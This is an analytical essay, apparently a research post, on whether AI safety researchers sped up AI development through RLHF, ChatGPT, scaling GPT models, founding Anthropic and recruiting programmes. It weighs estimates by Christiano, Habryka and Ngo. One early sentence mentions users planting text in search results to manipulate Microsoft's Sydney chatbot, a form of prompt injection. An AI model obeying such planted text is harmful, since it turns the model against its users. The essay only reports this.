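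Habryka argued that if Sydney was trained on transcripts without RLHF, it shows that this method produces a chatbot with no commercial future. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly even by the standards of supervised fine-tuning. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a dialogue model Google had in early 2022, did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

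Sydney could also search the web, unlike ChatGPT at the time, and some users planted text in search results to manipulate it. Even if Microsoft had not used RLHF, the comparison would therefore mix the effects of RLHF with those of web search and careless training. Microsoft also released Sydney, so at least one large company was willing to release a badly behaved chatbot to the public.

People also liked some chatbots that may not have used RLHF. One commenter mentioned Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and seemed to rely mostly on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue. The commenter added that its developers might have used RLHF too.

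On this evidence, RLHF probably made ChatGPT somewhat better than a supervised model that learned only from written examples, so "very similar" overstates how close the two would have been. But nobody has shown that the public would have ignored a slightly worse chatbot that was free and easy to use, and no experiment supports Habryka's estimate that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

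### Would others have developed RLHF?

The idea of learning from human preferences is older than OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues list many earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues made this approach work with modern neural networks and on much harder tasks. Other researchers had also begun to apply human feedback to language. Ouyang and colleagues cite such work on translation from as early as 2016 and on dialogue from 2019, and say it influenced OpenAI's work.

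RLHF would therefore probably have been developed eventually without the safety researchers. It is much harder to say how long someone else would have taken to apply it to a large language model. If Habryka remembered correctly, Christiano once argued that RLHF was probably not a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise people more interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. This argument holds only if companies are good at spotting valuable methods.

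Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is a counterexample. DeepMind built Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in 2022. Ngo quotes Hassabis as saying that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Both remarks support Habryka, since the head of a company famous for reinforcement learning had underestimated RLHF and later considered it necessary. But Hassabis was looking back after RLHF had worked, and he was comparing Sparrow with raw language models, which had no fine-tuning, so the quotation doesn't show how well a well-made supervised chatbot would have done.

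#### Schulman's team

Christiano thought Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, was the person most likely to have developed RLHF independently. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought he would have made the same move without the earlier work on RLHF, and would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Schulman's technical record makes this plausible. He had led the development of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in both the 2020 summarisation work and InstructGPT. Christiano and colleagues had also used one of his earlier algorithms for their simulated robots.

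Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Ngo describes Schulman as mainly a reinforcement learning researcher, though sympathetic enough to safety to have co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early paper on the subject.

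Their disagreement mixes two questions. One is whether safety research was necessary, which depends on whether Schulman could have built ChatGPT without the earlier papers. The other is whether the safety movement as a whole was necessary, which depends on whether he would have built it if he had never cared about safety. Christiano's argument is a reasonable answer to the first question but a weak answer to the second, because Schulman belonged to the movement, at least loosely.

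#### Google, DeepMind and Anthropic

In 2021, Google researchers published FLAN, which taught language models to follow instructions by supervised training on many existing language tasks, without RLHF. One commenter thought this general idea was obvious to anyone who wanted to sell language models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did worse after training on FLAN than on OpenAI's own example answers. Ouyang and colleagues thought one reason was that FLAN contained too many tasks that can be graded automatically, such as sorting texts into categories, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas. Any company with customers could have discovered this and collected better examples. FLAN therefore supports the view that others would soon have made a supervised chatbot, but it is not evidence that they would have developed RLHF.

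DeepMind and Anthropic also built chatbots with RLHF in 2022, but the people involved had close ties to OpenAI's safety work. Irving, who led the development of DeepMind's Sparrow, was an author of OpenAI's 2019 paper. Amodei was an author of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers before he led Anthropic. Amanda Askell is listed as an author of InstructGPT, with a note that she had since moved to Anthropic, where she was first author of its own paper on a language assistant. Habryka had already refused to count Anthropic because of these ties. He also said that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF, which overlooks Sparrow unless it is excluded for the same reason.

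He was right to exclude them if the question is what would have happened without safety researchers, because three projects by former colleagues are not independent discoveries. But this also means critics cannot attribute the result to OpenAI's team alone. If that team had stopped work in 2021, the others might well have produced an RLHF chatbot within a year or so, because they already had the people and the knowledge.

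Some evidence suggests that RLHF spread beyond safety teams. Ngo recalls working with Leike and Miljan Martic on DeepMind's safety team in 2019, using imitation and RLHF to train virtual characters to follow instructions. A larger group at DeepMind later did similar work, though it may have been copying the safety team. After 2017 anyone could read how the method worked, so the fact that nobody else invented it independently does not show that nobody else could have.

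The evidence supports a limited version of the critics' claim. Safety researchers got RLHF working on large language models earlier than others would have. Without them, RLHF might have come only slightly later if engineers at another company had picked up the idea, or a few years later if those engineers' managers had shared Hassabis's doubts. A chatbot trained with supervised fine-tuning alone could have reached the public in the meantime, so something like ChatGPT might have been delayed less than RLHF was.

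If ChatGPT owed more to its base model than to RLHF, as Christiano argued, then the people who built the base models deserve more of the responsibility. This is awkward for the field because some of them cared about safety too. Christiano recognised this, and wrote that the best argument for a negative impact concerned safety-minded people who helped to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff".

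## How much did ChatGPT and the movement of researchers speed up AI?

Even if we knew exactly how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, we still wouldn't know how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Other people did most of what followed its release. Rival companies changed their plans, investors put in more money, and researchers changed jobs and took what they knew with them. In early 2023, Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate how many weeks the release had sped up AI by, and their estimates differ by a factor of about five.

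### How rivals reacted

According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, executives at OpenAI's competitors did not make large language models a priority until after ChatGPT, although programmers had been given access to GPT-3 in June 2020. At Google, the head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not take up the idea. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) asked for resources to train large language models and had to scrape together their own computers. Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Baidu treated the models as one more research project.

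ChatGPT gave other companies a reason to release chatbots, because it showed that the public wanted them. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. Google's leaders declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented the Bing chatbot the next day. In April, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined laboratory built the Gemini models.

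There is good evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's behaviour. Google already had the technology but had chosen not to prioritise it, and it acted within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft. It had backed OpenAI since 2019, and its Bing chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so some of the work must have started before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

Without ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot or GPT-4 might have set off the same race. Microsoft presented its chatbot ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI released GPT-4 about five weeks after that. But Microsoft might have waited longer if ChatGPT had not shown that people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, and GPT-4 might have drawn less attention if only programmers could have used it.

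### Investment before and after the release

Nobody publishes a total for AI investment that everyone accepts, because companies don't separate AI from the rest of their business. Capital expenditure, the money a company spends on lasting things such as buildings and computers, is a rough substitute that companies report in much the same way each year. The annual accounts of Alphabet, which owns Google, and Microsoft give these figures:

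| | Alphabet (calendar year) | Microsoft (year to June) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $24.6 billion | $20.6 billion |
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | $23.9 billion |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | $44.5 billion |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $64.6 billion |

This table doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect on spending. Alphabet spent $60 billion more in 2025 than in 2022, the year of the release, but its spending was already rising. It grew by 28% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about $66 billion in 2025, which leaves $26 billion for everything new in those three years.

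The same method gives an absurd answer for 2023. With 28% growth, Alphabet would have invested $40 billion, but it invested $32 billion. The method therefore implies that ChatGPT reduced Google's investment by $8 billion while the company was under a code red. A single year's growth is a poor guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT, and the figures include warehouses and offices. They also don't capture any shift of existing staff and computers to language models, which Google could make immediately.

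Even a reliable baseline would not isolate ChatGPT's effect, because by 2025 investors had also seen GPT-4 and several generations of later models, and businesses were paying for them. Only some of that happened because of ChatGPT's success.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo uses the size of the AI boom to argue that the supply of hardware was never as fixed as defenders of the overhang argument assumed. He reports that AI investment made up 39% of inflation-adjusted US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. These figures are good evidence for his argument, but they have the same limits as Alphabet's accounts as evidence of what one release caused.

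Some of the new money comes from people with backgrounds in AI safety. Ngo's example is Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. According to Ngo, the fund has just put $400 million into an attempt to remove a bottleneck in chip production.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already done. Christiano called this unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, and thought it would make more sense to ask how many dollars of investment the release had brought forward, and by how long. Habryka replied that he expected most of the increase to come from Google's internal budgets and the rest of the industry, not from money for OpenAI.

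Christiano then asked Habryka how much the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside established ones such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could differ by about 50% between good and bad years, and that about half of that difference depended on which products took off. By that estimate, $50–125 billion of investment depended on products. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so he thought it was fair to attribute $10 billion of that to it.

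One commenter thought the total was far too high. The commenter calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 new employees and their equipment, when each had only about 100,000 to 200,000 employees. The commenter instead guessed $50 billion for the large companies combined. Company accounts give this lower figure some support. Alphabet and Microsoft together reported about $60 billion of capital expenditure for 2023, which covers all purposes but excludes salaries.

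Habryka was in effect claiming that products account for a quarter of total investment, and ChatGPT for 8% to 20% of that quarter. On those figures, ChatGPT accounts for 2% to 5% of total investment, and a smaller total would not change that share.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was willing to accept $10 billion, and the argument moved on to what it meant for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI):

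| Estimate | Whose | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more investment | Christiano | Habryka's $10 billion and his total are both right |
| Less than 1 week sooner | Christiano | The increase lasts for a single year |
| 1–2 weeks sooner | Christiano | Total investment rises by 2–5%, and the extra money is typical AI money |
| 1–4 weeks sooner | Christiano | All the effects of the release count, compared with not releasing ChatGPT |
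| 8–16 weeks sooner | Habryka | The extra money aims more directly at AGI, the increase lasts, and there is a small chance of a very large effect |

Habryka thought a good part of the new money would go to companies trying to build AGI rather than to ordinary applications, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as harmful as the average dollar in AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from the lasting increase and from the possibility that ChatGPT transformed the race.

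That possibility makes his figure an average over very different outcomes. If there were a 90% chance that ChatGPT sped up AI by five weeks and a 10% chance that it did so by 60, the average would be 10.5 weeks, even though the most likely effect would be five. If someone later established that the effect was five weeks, Habryka's estimate could still have been reasonable when he made it.

All of these figures are for ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which by his own numbers is at least four to eight weeks. Half of Christiano's estimate would be between four days and two weeks, but he thought RLHF's share was much smaller than half.

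Both men also knew that an estimate in weeks omits other effects. Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race than about when AGI would arrive. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI companies, and he expected regulation to be harder with both of them committed to the race. A commenter disagreed that regulation would be harder, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. The commenter added that a run of startling products might frighten the public into demanding regulation.

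### How extra money becomes extra speed

Christiano said that his conversion from investment to time depended on how fast investment was growing, among other things. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI arrives when yearly spending reaches a certain level, and spending grows by a fraction g each year. If something raises spending by a fraction x in every year from now on, AGI arrives earlier by

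ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

This gives:

| Yearly growth in spending | 2% more spending | 5% more spending |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.6 weeks | 11.4 weeks |
| 50% | 2.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 100% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |

When spending grows quickly, an extra 5% saves little time because the industry would soon have reached the higher level anyway. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks fits very fast growth, or slower growth if progress depends only partly on money. With growth of 25%, an extra 5% reaches Habryka's range without special assumptions about where the money goes.

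Alphabet's capital expenditure grew by 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. At those rates, an extra 5% of spending equals about five weeks of growth, which is a little above Christiano's range and below Habryka's. This would modestly support a low estimate if ChatGPT had caused none of the growth.

But ChatGPT may have made spending grow faster, which would have a much bigger effect than a one-time rise in its level. If spending has to grow tenfold before AGI arrives, that takes 5.7 years at 50% a year and 5.3 years at 55%. The difference is about 22 weeks, more than even Habryka estimated. Nobody would notice such a small change in the growth rate from a single company's accounts.

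Christiano expected GPT-4 to draw the public's attention to AI if ChatGPT had not, and GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom, with everything since then happening 15 weeks later, ChatGPT sped up AI by 15 weeks, which is near the top of Habryka's range. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks requires the further assumption that companies would have caught up after a late start, or that much of the research leading to AGI did not depend on the boom. The speedup could be well above 15 weeks only if GPT-4 would not have been an adequate substitute.

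Events since 2023 therefore fit both estimates. The boom grew large enough to make Habryka's worry about extreme effects look reasonable, while the quick arrival of other chatbots supports Christiano's view that the release could not have made years of difference.

Newer guesses address different questions. One critic of Anthropic, for example, thinks that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This guess covers everything OpenAI did and concerns the date of a chatbot, so it cannot be compared with an estimate of how much one release changed the arrival date of AGI. The critic also says that the analysis is not balanced.

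### Credits that add up to too much

Christiano's early objection to the $10 billion was that credits of this size would add up to far more than the total. He listed other causes, including OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection.

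Variance is the average squared distance between a quantity and its expected value. The variances of independent causes add up to the variance of the total, but the typical sizes of their effects do not. Suppose 100 independent causes each push investment $10 billion above or below what people expected, with equal probability. In billions of dollars, each has a variance of 10², or 100. Together they have a variance of 10,000, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is $100 billion.

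If all 100 causes pushed investment up, it would be $1,000 billion above expectations. This almost never happens, because most of the pushes cancel out. Investment usually ends up within about $100 billion of the expected figure, even though each cause moved it by $10 billion.

In this example, each cause accounts for 1% of the variance, although its effect is 10% of the standard deviation. Habryka confused these two scales when he said that ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of the variance that products could explain. If the $50–125 billion is a standard deviation, an effect of $10 billion would account for only 0.6% to 4% of the variance. He admitted that he had been thinking about the maths slightly wrong. The correction makes his $10 billion figure easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT had an effect of that size.

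The argument also assumes that the causes were independent, and they were not. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money to train its models, and ChatGPT depended on OpenAI. If the effects of two causes each have a standard deviation of $10 billion, their combined effect has a standard deviation of about $14 billion if they are independent, but $20 billion if they are perfectly correlated. An assessor who lists OpenAI, Microsoft's investment and ChatGPT as separate causes of the boom counts some of the same money several times. Christiano's original complaint is fair when applied to such a list.

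### The people who scaled up GPT

Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models. Some of the researchers who did so at OpenAI had also worked on RLHF.

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever were mainly responsible for GPT-1. According to Hao, Amodei then saw language models as a way to take research on human feedback beyond toy problems. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences. He and other safety researchers trained larger and larger versions, which led to GPT-2. In Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls that they had struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger".

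Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when people called a model large if it was trained on a few dozen. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay the release, to give itself time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up.

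The larger models also helped OpenAI raise money. Bill Gates was the only holdout among the senior people at Microsoft considering an investment, and Hao reports that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 swayed him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

This is stronger evidence of acceleration than anything in the dispute over RLHF, because it connects named people to a decision that others at the time thought extreme. But it doesn't show what would have happened without them. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest possible risk, so none of them needed a safety argument. OpenAI would probably have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei, though it might have started smaller or later.

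It is also hard to say which safety researchers supported aggressive scaling. Mallaby names Christiano as one of them, but Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed the strategy inside the company. Both books were based on extensive research, but Mallaby may have this detail wrong, and an outsider dividing the blame would have no way to tell.

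### Irving at DeepMind

A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge to the new employer without removing it from the old one, unlike money, which only one company can spend. The clearest example of such a transfer is Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019.

DeepMind's leaders doubted at the time that language alone could lead to AGI. Ngo recalls that the few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed an AI needed some kind of body, so they trained agents in virtual worlds. The only language work he remembers from then took place in game-like settings. Hassabis thought words were of limited use to a system with no contact with the things they describe.

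Irving answered with a paper he had first written at OpenAI. "Language Is Enough" argued that the people who wrote all that text had contact with the world and had put what they learned into words. Mallaby writes that Irving also knew OpenAI had trained unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not reveal this to his new colleagues, but he could tell them with some authority that they needed to do better. In Mallaby's account, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

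Hao gives more weight to GPT-3, which she says convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models. If DeepMind would have done so without Irving, he brought the change forward by at most eight months, the time between his arrival and GPT-3's release to programmers, and his effect on AGI would have been smaller still. If DeepMind would have stuck to virtual worlds without him even after GPT-3, as Google's leaders stuck to their own plans, he made a bigger difference. Either way, one well-placed person could have as large an effect as the one Christiano and Habryka were estimating for ChatGPT.

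Irving later left for the UK's AI Security Institute. In a post about the move, which Ngo quotes in a footnote, he wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he still thinks the arguments are right in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### The founding of Anthropic

In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic as a company that would put safety first. Most of the seven founders had co-written OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, so the company began with some of the best knowledge of how to build large models.

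Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", argued that researchers should tackle a problem directly if they can, and that alignment researchers had previously had an excuse not to because no broadly capable AI existed to work on. Ngo finds this absurd. In his view, Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making existing assistants more helpful, honest and harmless. He also complains that Amodei did much to start the AI race at OpenAI and now presents it as a problem for Anthropic to solve.

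Ngo does give Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Rivals can't copy a chatbot that a company keeps private, and investors can't get excited about it, so holding Claude back could have limited Anthropic's effect on competition and investment, at least for a few months. But Anthropic kept training models and hiring skilled people, and it was ready to compete as soon as ChatGPT came out. The delay may therefore have done little to limit what the company added to the industry's know-how.

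It is hard to tell whether founding Anthropic sped up or slowed down AI overall, and harder still to measure by how much. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have gone on improving its models, so their departure may have slowed the leading company. But it also gave the industry another strong competitor, which raised money and hired people who might otherwise have worked on something else. One participant in a later discussion argued that Anthropic caught up from far behind because its staff took the prospect of self-improving AI more seriously than their rivals did. If so, ideas from the safety community were among its commercial advantages. The argument is plausible, but the participant did not support it by comparing the companies' research.

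### Did recruitment for AI safety feed the companies?

Only a few people have founded AI companies, but the safety field has spent years recruiting students and young professionals, and some of them now build AI at the companies that safety researchers worry about.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) defends this recruitment. Its author works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that gave more than $150 million in 2025 to courses, fellowships, events and student groups. In 2023 the team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers, and 60% named something it was funding among their top four influences. The most common were university groups (25%) and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%).

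The author warns that the sample was not representative and that people may have thought of the funder's own programmes because the funder was asking. A more serious problem for studying acceleration is that the survey went to people who were doing work the team valued, or seemed likely to do it. Someone who joined the same student group as a respondent but went on to make models more powerful was less likely to receive the survey.

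An appendix on possible harms mentions misrepresenting ideas, alienating potential allies and empowering people who make things worse. The author's best guess is that the field's work has been very positive overall. This is an honest personal judgment from someone whose job is to fund that work.

In a discussion of the post, one participant worried that these programmes create a route into capabilities work. A defender replied with a made-up example of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme sends 500 people to each side, capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%, so the defender reasoned that the programme does good even if half its graduates go into capabilities work. That is true only if the balance between the two kinds of research is what matters. If the main danger is that AGI arrives before anyone is ready, the extra 500 capabilities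 researchers still bring AGI closer.

The best-documented programme is MATS, which pairs newcomers with established safety researchers for about three months. One participant quoted figures from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* showing that 78% of alumni were doing alignment research, in a job or independently, and only 1.4% were working on capabilities. The 1.4% appears to be one person, because the analysis lists three alumni under capabilities but notes that two of them answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three said they worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, though one of them combined it with alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

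Later figures are less favourable. A commenter writing on behalf of MATS said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one in capabilities. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% work on capabilities, or some 45 of the 446 people the programme had trained. In a separate count of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, an estimated 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The definitions differ, so these numbers don't contradict each other, but the answer depends heavily on who counts as working on capabilities.

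The commenter from MATS also guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, and said that 10 would not be crazy either. At an exchange rate like that, a ratio of 8:1 is excellent. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the exchange rate, which nobody has measured and which the critics would dispute.

The ratio also counts every safety job as a benefit, but Ngo's history is largely about safety jobs that advanced capabilities. Suppose each capabilities job does 1 unit of harm, and each safety job does 0.3 units of good but also 0.4 units of harm by speeding up AI. Eight safety jobs and one capabilities job would then do 1.8 units of net harm. One participant raised a more technical version of this worry, that methods that can align today's models but not much stronger ones may mainly help companies move faster.

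The commenter's exchange rate is for a typical researcher, so it doesn't account for the few who found AI companies. The commenter conceded that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to interest talented people in the risks of AI. If those companies count, the commenter wrote, the whole enterprise has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Habryka, the critic of RLHF, objected to that calculation. He argued that anyone who counts the AI companies among the movement's harms has to count its benefits just as broadly. He said the movement had a long public record of worrying about these problems for altruistic reasons, and was one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration. Another participant agreed, and doubted that people would have used the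 extra time well if AI had developed more slowly, since without the movement they would have understood the same risks less well.

Habryka's rule is right, but following it does not settle whether the total effect was good or bad. The benefits he named are at least as diffuse as the acceleration, and he found it "pretty plausible" that the total was strongly negative. He also doubts that a single total is very useful. He expects programmes to do harm if they steer people towards jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and to do good if they put people where they are rewarded for helping others understand what is going on.

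The effect of past recruitment may also be a poor guide to its effect now. In 2021 Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, predicted that safety researchers would speed up AI quite a bit. One participant in another discussion thought she had been right, because few other people took AGI seriously then and the safety community supplied much of the talent for companies that did. Now that the idea of AGI is widespread and the industry has enormous sums to spend, one more recruit should make less difference.

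A critic replied that most researchers who talk about AGI today do so because it has become respectable. In the critic's view, the people who think for themselves about where AI is heading still do the most to speed it up, because they work out what to build next, and the safety community still attracts them. The two accounts differ on where the next important ideas will come from, so the origins of future advances could provide some evidence, if companies reveal who had the ideas.

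## Do the published judgments of RLHF research show the bias?

Few of RLHF's developers have published a judgment of whether it did more good than harm. The most detailed is Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in January 2023. In it he explains why he worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 and why he still stood behind that choice. Irving's remarks on leaving DeepMind, described earlier, are much shorter, and his judgment is mixed. Neither Leike nor Schulman appears to have published anything comparable.

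One essay cannot establish how safety researchers in general judge their work, and those who publish such essays may be more careful than those who don't. But readers can check whether Christiano judged benefits and harms by the same standards.

### What Christiano counted

Christiano argues that researchers need to solve basic alignment problems before they can work productively on harder ones. Once RLHF exists, they can study how it fails instead of speculating, and other people take the remaining problems more seriously. Some more ambitious methods build on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Building RLHF also gave researchers practice in turning theory into working systems.

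He does not quantify any of these benefits. In his history of the project, he mentions a follow-up paper on people using AI systems to solve parts of a task, but he does not say what that paper achieved.

He then answers four objections:

| Objection to RLHF research | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| It makes AI more profitable and so speeds up progress | It matters little to profits so far, and others would increasingly have done it anyway |
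| It covers up problems without fixing them | People can still train models without it, and would otherwise cover up the problems in cruder ways |
| It is less safe than training by imitation | This is probably false for equally useful models, but he is uncertain |
| The whole approach cannot work, so a first step is worthless | This would be a powerful objection if true, but he thinks the arguments for it fail |

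On the first objection, Christiano adds that safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI, so people should expect their accidental contribution to be small. He accepts that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation. But, as Ngo complains, the original essay apparently did not mention the most obvious case, ChatGPT, which had come out about two months earlier. The essay now mentions it only in a footnote that Christiano says he added long afterwards.

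Unequal visibility can't explain this omission, because everyone in the field had noticed ChatGPT. Christiano may have left it out because he thought RLHF had little to do with its success, as he argued when Habryka raised it in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He may also have found the subject uncomfortable. Either way, someone who read only the essay would have missed the main evidence for the objection.

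The footnote, which Christiano had added by May 2024, contains his only estimate of the harm. He "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He puts the speedup at a few tenths of a percent over those years, or perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days. He concedes that this is in some sense a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant.

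Christiano still doubts that the speedup did much damage. If the world noticed AI a week early, it lost a week like those of 2018, when he thinks people were doing little to reduce the risks. Raemon, who wants more quiet years for work on problems that companies ignore, would presumably value that week more. Christiano could therefore be right about the size of the speedup and wrong about how much damage it did, or the reverse.

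Christiano put a number on the acceleration but none on the benefits. A simple version of the bias would lead an assessor to do nearly the opposite, measuring the benefits and ignoring the acceleration. However, he gave his number only after people had criticised the essay, and nobody can calculate a net effect without a figure for the benefits.

The essay is weaker in its use of counterfactuals. Christiano compares the benefits of RLHF with a world where nobody has built it, or where alignment researchers deliberately avoid anything that would make AI useful, but when he discusses harms, he expects companies to adopt RLHF later or find cruder substitutes. If companies would have built RLHF anyway, safety researchers could also have studied its failures later. In the comments he argues that the early start was worth more to safety research than to companies, which could reconcile the two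 comparisons, but in the essay he doesn't make that argument or estimate how long the head start was.

### What counts against a charge of bias

Christiano warns readers not to assume that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He wants researchers to justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure. This warning is mostly about future work, so it requires little criticism of his own past work.

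Other admissions weaken his case more. He writes that his original schedule for applying RLHF to language models was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In the comments he volunteers the hundredfold misjudgment of model size described earlier, and says the objection based on it is the most compelling one he knows against the work's impact. He accepts that people could reasonably see ChatGPT's release as a "really destructive decision" by OpenAI, his former employer. He also points out the flaw in his own argument against Habryka's $10 billion estimate, when someone who only wanted to win would have kept quiet.

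But he does not seem to have changed his verdict in response to his own best objection. When he later added the footnote to the essay, he discussed the harm again but did not revise what he had written about the benefits.

His reasons appear to predate the events they might excuse. He says he first posted on the topic in 2015, before he joined OpenAI full-time and seven years before ChatGPT. The essay opens with views he says he has held since then, and he expects disagreements about RLHF to come down to them. If his old posts confirm this, he did not invent his main reasons afterwards, though he could still have overestimated how well the plan worked.

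### Ngo's charge of rationalisation

In *What just happened?*, Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective at all, but finds it defensive and far below Christiano's usual standards. Ngo attributes this to the many ways people can imagine the past going differently. Someone who badly wants to have an impact, or to fit in at work, can concentrate on the versions that suit them without deliberately lying. This fits Kunda's finding that wishes influence beliefs most when the evidence is unclear.

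Ngo also sees a mismatch between what researchers argued and what they built. Christiano's theoretical work relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, but the language model papers used reinforcement learning as well because it worked better. Ngo recalls people arguing that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning to language models, which he takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere.

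This is weak evidence of insincerity. Ngo does not remember who first made the argument, so the people who argued for language models may not be the ones who applied RLHF to them. RLHF is also only a short final stage of training, so someone could sincerely fear an agent that had learned everything from rewards and still accept a short stage of RLHF.

Ngo's best evidence is about himself. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When Sam Altman claimed that faster progress would help safety, Ngo flinched from the possibility that he should stop taking Altman at his word. While writing his history, he reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few pre-ChatGPT discussions of the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that such posts would alienate OpenAI, though he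 reconstructed that motive later and only the vote is on record.

Ngo's confession makes it credible that ambition and fear distorted people's judgment at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about Christiano, who left at the start of 2021, the year Ngo joined. Ngo expects that most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige than he did, though he thinks similar feelings distorted their reasoning too.

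One commenter objected that if people had mainly wanted influence, it would be surprising that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory. Ngo replied that he was thinking mostly of people who join a prestigious company and then do what their colleagues approve of. He said such people gain less by staying after a few years, so he did not find the two departures very surprising. He may be right, but neither staying nor leaving is much evidence of ambition if ambition explains both.

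### Would an honest assessor have written the same essay?

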